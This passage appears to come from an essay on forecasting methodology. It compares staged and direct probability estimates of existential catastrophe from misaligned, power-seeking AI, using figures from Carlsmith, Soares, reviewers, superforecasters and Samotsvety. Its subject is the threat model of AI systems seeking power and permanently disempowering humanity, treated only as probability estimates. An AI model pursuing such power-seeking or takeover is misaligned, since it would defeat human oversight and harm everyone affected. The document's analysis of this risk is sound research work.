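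Carlsmith's prediction about his critics therefore proves less than it seems to. Anyone who makes the charge has to reject at least one of his six numbers, because accepting them all and rejecting only their product would be a mistake in arithmetic.

The way the gap divides among the premises can't settle the matter either. Soares's numbers are all so close to 100% that the shares mostly reflect where Carlsmith's numbers are low. Comparing Carlsmith with a hypothetical critic who gave every premise 100% would produce shares of 15%, 8%, 31%, 15%, 31% and 2%, almost the same as in the table. The shares would also look like this if Soares were the one in error and had let a single strong conviction raise all his numbers.

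Soares disagreed with Carlsmith about both AI and the method of estimating its risk. He thought Carlsmith's format would make survival look too likely unless Carlsmith was very skilled at giving extreme conditional probabilities, and he saw no evidence of that skill.

The six numbers alone can't show which explanation is right. One way to find out is to ask Soares and Carlsmith about the same facts outside the list. If they differed only over the format, they should agree about how the head of a company would react to an AI's plan to kill everyone, or whether a disaster that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans. They gave clearly different answers to the first question. On the second, Soares mainly doubted that an AI disaster would stop at that size. They therefore disagree about the world, even on questions that don't involve multiplying probabilities.

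Another test is whether a forecaster's numbers change without new evidence about AI. Someone who has hedged or conditioned badly should revise upward after thinking about the mistake, while someone who disagrees about the facts should not. Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10% in 2022, and later explained that he had failed to imagine how frightened he would be of the machines described in his first premise. If the whole rise from 5.1% to 10% corrected a mistake of that kind, it closed about a quarter of the gap with Soares, measured in the same way as the shares above. The disagreement over AI would then account for the remaining factor of about seven, or somewhat less, since his new figure was more than 10%.

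A third check is to compare the probability a person gets by multiplying their stage estimates with the probability they give directly. Carlsmith's reviewers and the superforecasters provide some such comparisons.

### What the reviewers answered

Open Philanthropy sent reviewers Carlsmith's draft with a standard set of questions, *Alignment report reviewer questions*. The document said that the claims were imprecise and asked only for "a loose sense" of the reviewers' views, in the form of rough probabilities. Reviewers gave a probability for each of the six premises and then an overall probability of a catastrophe in which all six were true. Open Philanthropy shared the answers with Carlsmith by default, though reviewers could send private remarks separately.

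The published results include twelve people besides Carlsmith, one of whom, Soares, used the three-premise version. Their overall estimates range from 0.00002% to above 77%, with a median just under 3%. The table shows the nine who gave a probability for all six premises.

| Reviewer | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment | Damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
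| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
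| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Reviewers often reached similar totals for opposite reasons. The anonymous reviewer and Wallace both reported about 2% overall, though Wallace didn't answer the last question. The anonymous reviewer was twice as worried as Carlsmith about alignment but expected warning shots and corrections to prevent a trillion dollars of damage. Wallace gave feasibility only 10% but put the damage premise at 95%. Aschenbrenner gave the same numbers as Carlsmith for incentives, alignment and damage, but his total was a tenth of Carlsmith's because he doubted the other three premises. One wouldn't expect such specific beliefs about AI if the reviewers had mostly been filling in cautious numbers.

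The answers also show some sign of caution, with about two-fifths of the 54 lying between 30% and 70%. Nanda put five of his six numbers between 50% and 70%, close to the pattern Soares described, but Nanda's total of 9% is well above the roughly 1.6% that six estimates of 50% would give.

Imprecise premises may also encourage middling answers. Ben Garfinkel, who gave disempowerment 30%, wrote that he was still unsure what the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone would look like. He asked, for example, whether a world run by digital copies of human minds would count. He said this was one reason he struggled to put a probability on the report's central hypothesis. A vague question can make people hedge even if they have firm views about how AI will behave.

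But most of the gap between Garfinkel's estimate and the pessimists' comes from views he did hold. He expected APS systems to take longer to arrive, doubted the report's argument that most objectives lead to power-seeking, and thought developers might find it easy to select for systems that don't seek power. Differences over alignment and disempowerment account for about 59% of the gap between his total and Kokotajlo's, similar to their share of the gap between Carlsmith's and Soares's.

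### What the superforecasters answered

The largest set of answers comes from the superforecasters. In September 2022, 21 of them answered individually, including ten AI experts. The group later grew, and it made its last updates in May 2023, after a discussion. The table compares the medians in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* with Carlsmith's original numbers.

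| Premise | Superforecasters alone | After discussion | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 67.5% | 80% | 65% |
| Incentives | 85% | 90% | 80% |
| Alignment | 50% | 58% | 40% |
| A trillion dollars of damage | 30% | 25% | 65% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% | 40% |
| Catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% | 95% |
| Overall answer | 0.3% | 1% | 5% |

After discussion, the superforecasters' median probabilities for all three early premises were higher than Carlsmith's. Those medians multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. Their medians for the last three premises multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%. The superforecasters thought people would probably build these systems and find them hard to align, but would almost certainly stop them before they took over.

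Soares therefore disagrees with this group about what happens once misaligned systems are in use. The product of his six probabilities is about 330 times the product of the group's medians. The last three premises account for 90% of that gap, and disempowerment alone accounts for half. The group's median of 5% for disempowerment isn't a hedge, though it could still come from not taking the earlier premises seriously enough.

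Carlsmith didn't move far towards the superforecasters' view. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions set decades ahead, and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people worrying less than he does. He also thought the last premise was largely an ethical question, on which forecasting skill gives no special authority. Still, he became somewhat more sceptical of his own view, because he reasoned that if high numbers from the group would have made him more confident, low ones had to make him less confident.

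Carlsmith thought that much of the disagreement was about how much weight to give each consideration, rather than which considerations matter. This makes it harder to tell whether the two sides differ over method or over premises. Two people can know the same facts about warning shots and nuclear accidents and still choose 5% and 95%. These weights are hard to argue about, and Carlsmith suspected that good forecasters might have their greatest advantage in choosing them. A bias toward middling numbers would also be hardest to detect in the weights, because the written reasons would look the same with or without it.

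### Direct and staged forecasts by the same people

If splitting the risk into stages lowers people's estimates, their direct overall estimates should be higher than the product of their stage probabilities. Of the nine reviewers in the table above, eight gave an overall estimate within a percentage point of their product. Of the 21 superforecasters, 17 gave six usable stage probabilities and a single overall estimate. Thirteen of those 17 gave an overall estimate that matches their product after rounding, three gave a higher one, and one gave a lower one.

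The people whose figures match may simply have multiplied, as Lifland did when he wrote out the multiplication as his answer. The exceptions are more informative:

| Forecaster | Product | Overall figure |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | About 2%, given afterwards |
| Superforecaster (AI expert 9) | 0.4% | 15% |
| Superforecaster (AI expert 4) | 0.007% | 5% |
| Superforecaster (non-expert 1) | 2.8% | 5% |
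| Superforecaster (non-expert 6) | 16% | 12% |

Five of these six people thought the risk was higher than their own stage estimates implied, as the charge predicts. Garfinkel's case is particularly useful because he wasn't a pessimist. In the discussion of *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he wrote that his 0.4% estimate had surprised him and that he would have predicted "closer to a couple percent". He was sympathetic to the idea that the many steps had biased him downward, even if the argument really does have many steps. Carlsmith said he was sympathetic to it too.

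Kokotajlo's figure is weaker evidence, because he said in the same discussion that his real view was more pessimistic than his product for reasons related to the multiple-stage fallacy. So he raised the number because he believed in the bias, and the gap isn't independent proof of it. The same is true of Soares, who put his real probability above his 69%.

The comparisons also don't show which figure is better. Garfinkel may have guessed "a couple percent" without considering how many things had to go wrong, and working through the stages may have corrected that mistake. The size of the difference also varies a lot between comparisons. If Carlsmith's product was too low by the same factor as Kokotajlo's, his corrected total would be about 8%. With Garfinkel's factor of roughly five, it would be about 26%. The second figure would close more than half of the gap with Soares, so a large effect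 of method is possible, but that conclusion would depend on one man's recollection of what he would have guessed.

The superforecasters' medians for the individual premises multiply to 0.2%, while the group's overall answer was 1%. These group figures can't show that its members contradicted themselves, because a median of products needn't equal the product of medians. Suppose three people each give 90% to a different one of three premises and 10% to the other two. Everyone's product is 0.9%, but the median for every premise is 10%, and those medians multiply to 0.1%. The discrepancy can also go the other way. When the superforecasters worked alone, their medians multiplied to 0.9%, three times their median overall answer of 0.3%.

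### Estimates made without stages

Some groups have estimated the risk without a list of premises. One is Samotsvety, a forecasting group that Lifland helped to start, whose members have strong records on several forecasting platforms. In *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*, 11 members estimated the chance that misaligned AI will take over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe comes first. Their answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. Lifland dropped the highest and the lowest and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds, which gave a combined estimate of 25%.

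That is five times Carlsmith's original estimate, though for a deadline 30 years later. Most of the forecasters had read or at least skimmed his report and discussed it section by section. Lifland had expected a lot of scepticism, but almost all of them seemed to put the chance of disempowerment by 2070 at 5% or more, and many at 10% or more.

Samotsvety's members weren't a neutral sample, since some had joined through social connections with effective altruists. Lifland therefore also reported a figure of 14% for the five who hadn't been heavily involved in effective altruism before joining. By contrast, the superforecasters' median in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, also reached without Carlsmith's stages, was 0.38% for near-extinction. Estimates made without stages can be far above or far below Carlsmith's 5%, depending on who is asked and what exactly they are asked.

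Two groups also answered a similar question that assumes AGI by 2070, which removes the dispute about timelines. Samotsvety put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 38%, or 23% among the five members, against 6% from the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report. Samotsvety's question was broader, covering any existential catastrophe caused by AI rather than only loss of control. Lifland said the wider scope made some difference to his own forecast and guessed that it did for several others, though he gave most of the weight to misaligned takeovers. Both groups answered in a single step, so the number of stages can't explain the sixfold difference between 38% and 6%.

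Lifland estimated the risk both ways. His probabilities for the six premises gave 30% by 2070, and his direct estimate of a misaligned takeover by 2100 was 35%. The extra 30 years could easily account for the difference. If using six stages had seriously lowered his numbers, the gap would probably be wider, although by then he had reviewed the report and thought its framing made people too optimistic. He said that with more thought he could end up anywhere from 10% to 90%.

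It is hard to find direct estimates that staged ones haven't influenced. A participant in the tournament suspected that many people there had anchored on Carlsmith's estimate and the philosopher Toby Ord's 10%, both in the background material. The participant thought people saw those figures as the alarmist position and didn't want to go above them. If so, a low staged estimate held down some forecasts that didn't use stages.

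Professional forecasters mostly favour splitting questions up. Good Judgment presented the practice in July 2025 as part of "a Superforecaster's Toolbox" for complex questions, and a forecaster in the 2021 forum discussion recalled that the book *Superforecasting* also recommends it. Their support is a good reason not to treat every staged estimate as a mistake. But most of their experience is with questions that resolve within months or a few years, and even if splitting questions up improves short-range forecasts, it might not help with events in 2070.

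*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a later Forecasting Research Institute study, looked for questions whose answers would change the minds of forecasters who were concerned about AI and forecasters who were sceptical. The most important questions for the concerned group tended to be about alignment and alignment research, while those for the sceptics tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI seeks power in harmful ways. Popular topics such as AI's near-term economic effects mattered much less to both groups. The two sides also disagreed less about risk over longer periods, which suggests that part of their dispute was about timing. The study concluded that answering one group's questions would often fail to persuade the other, because the groups were unsure about different things.
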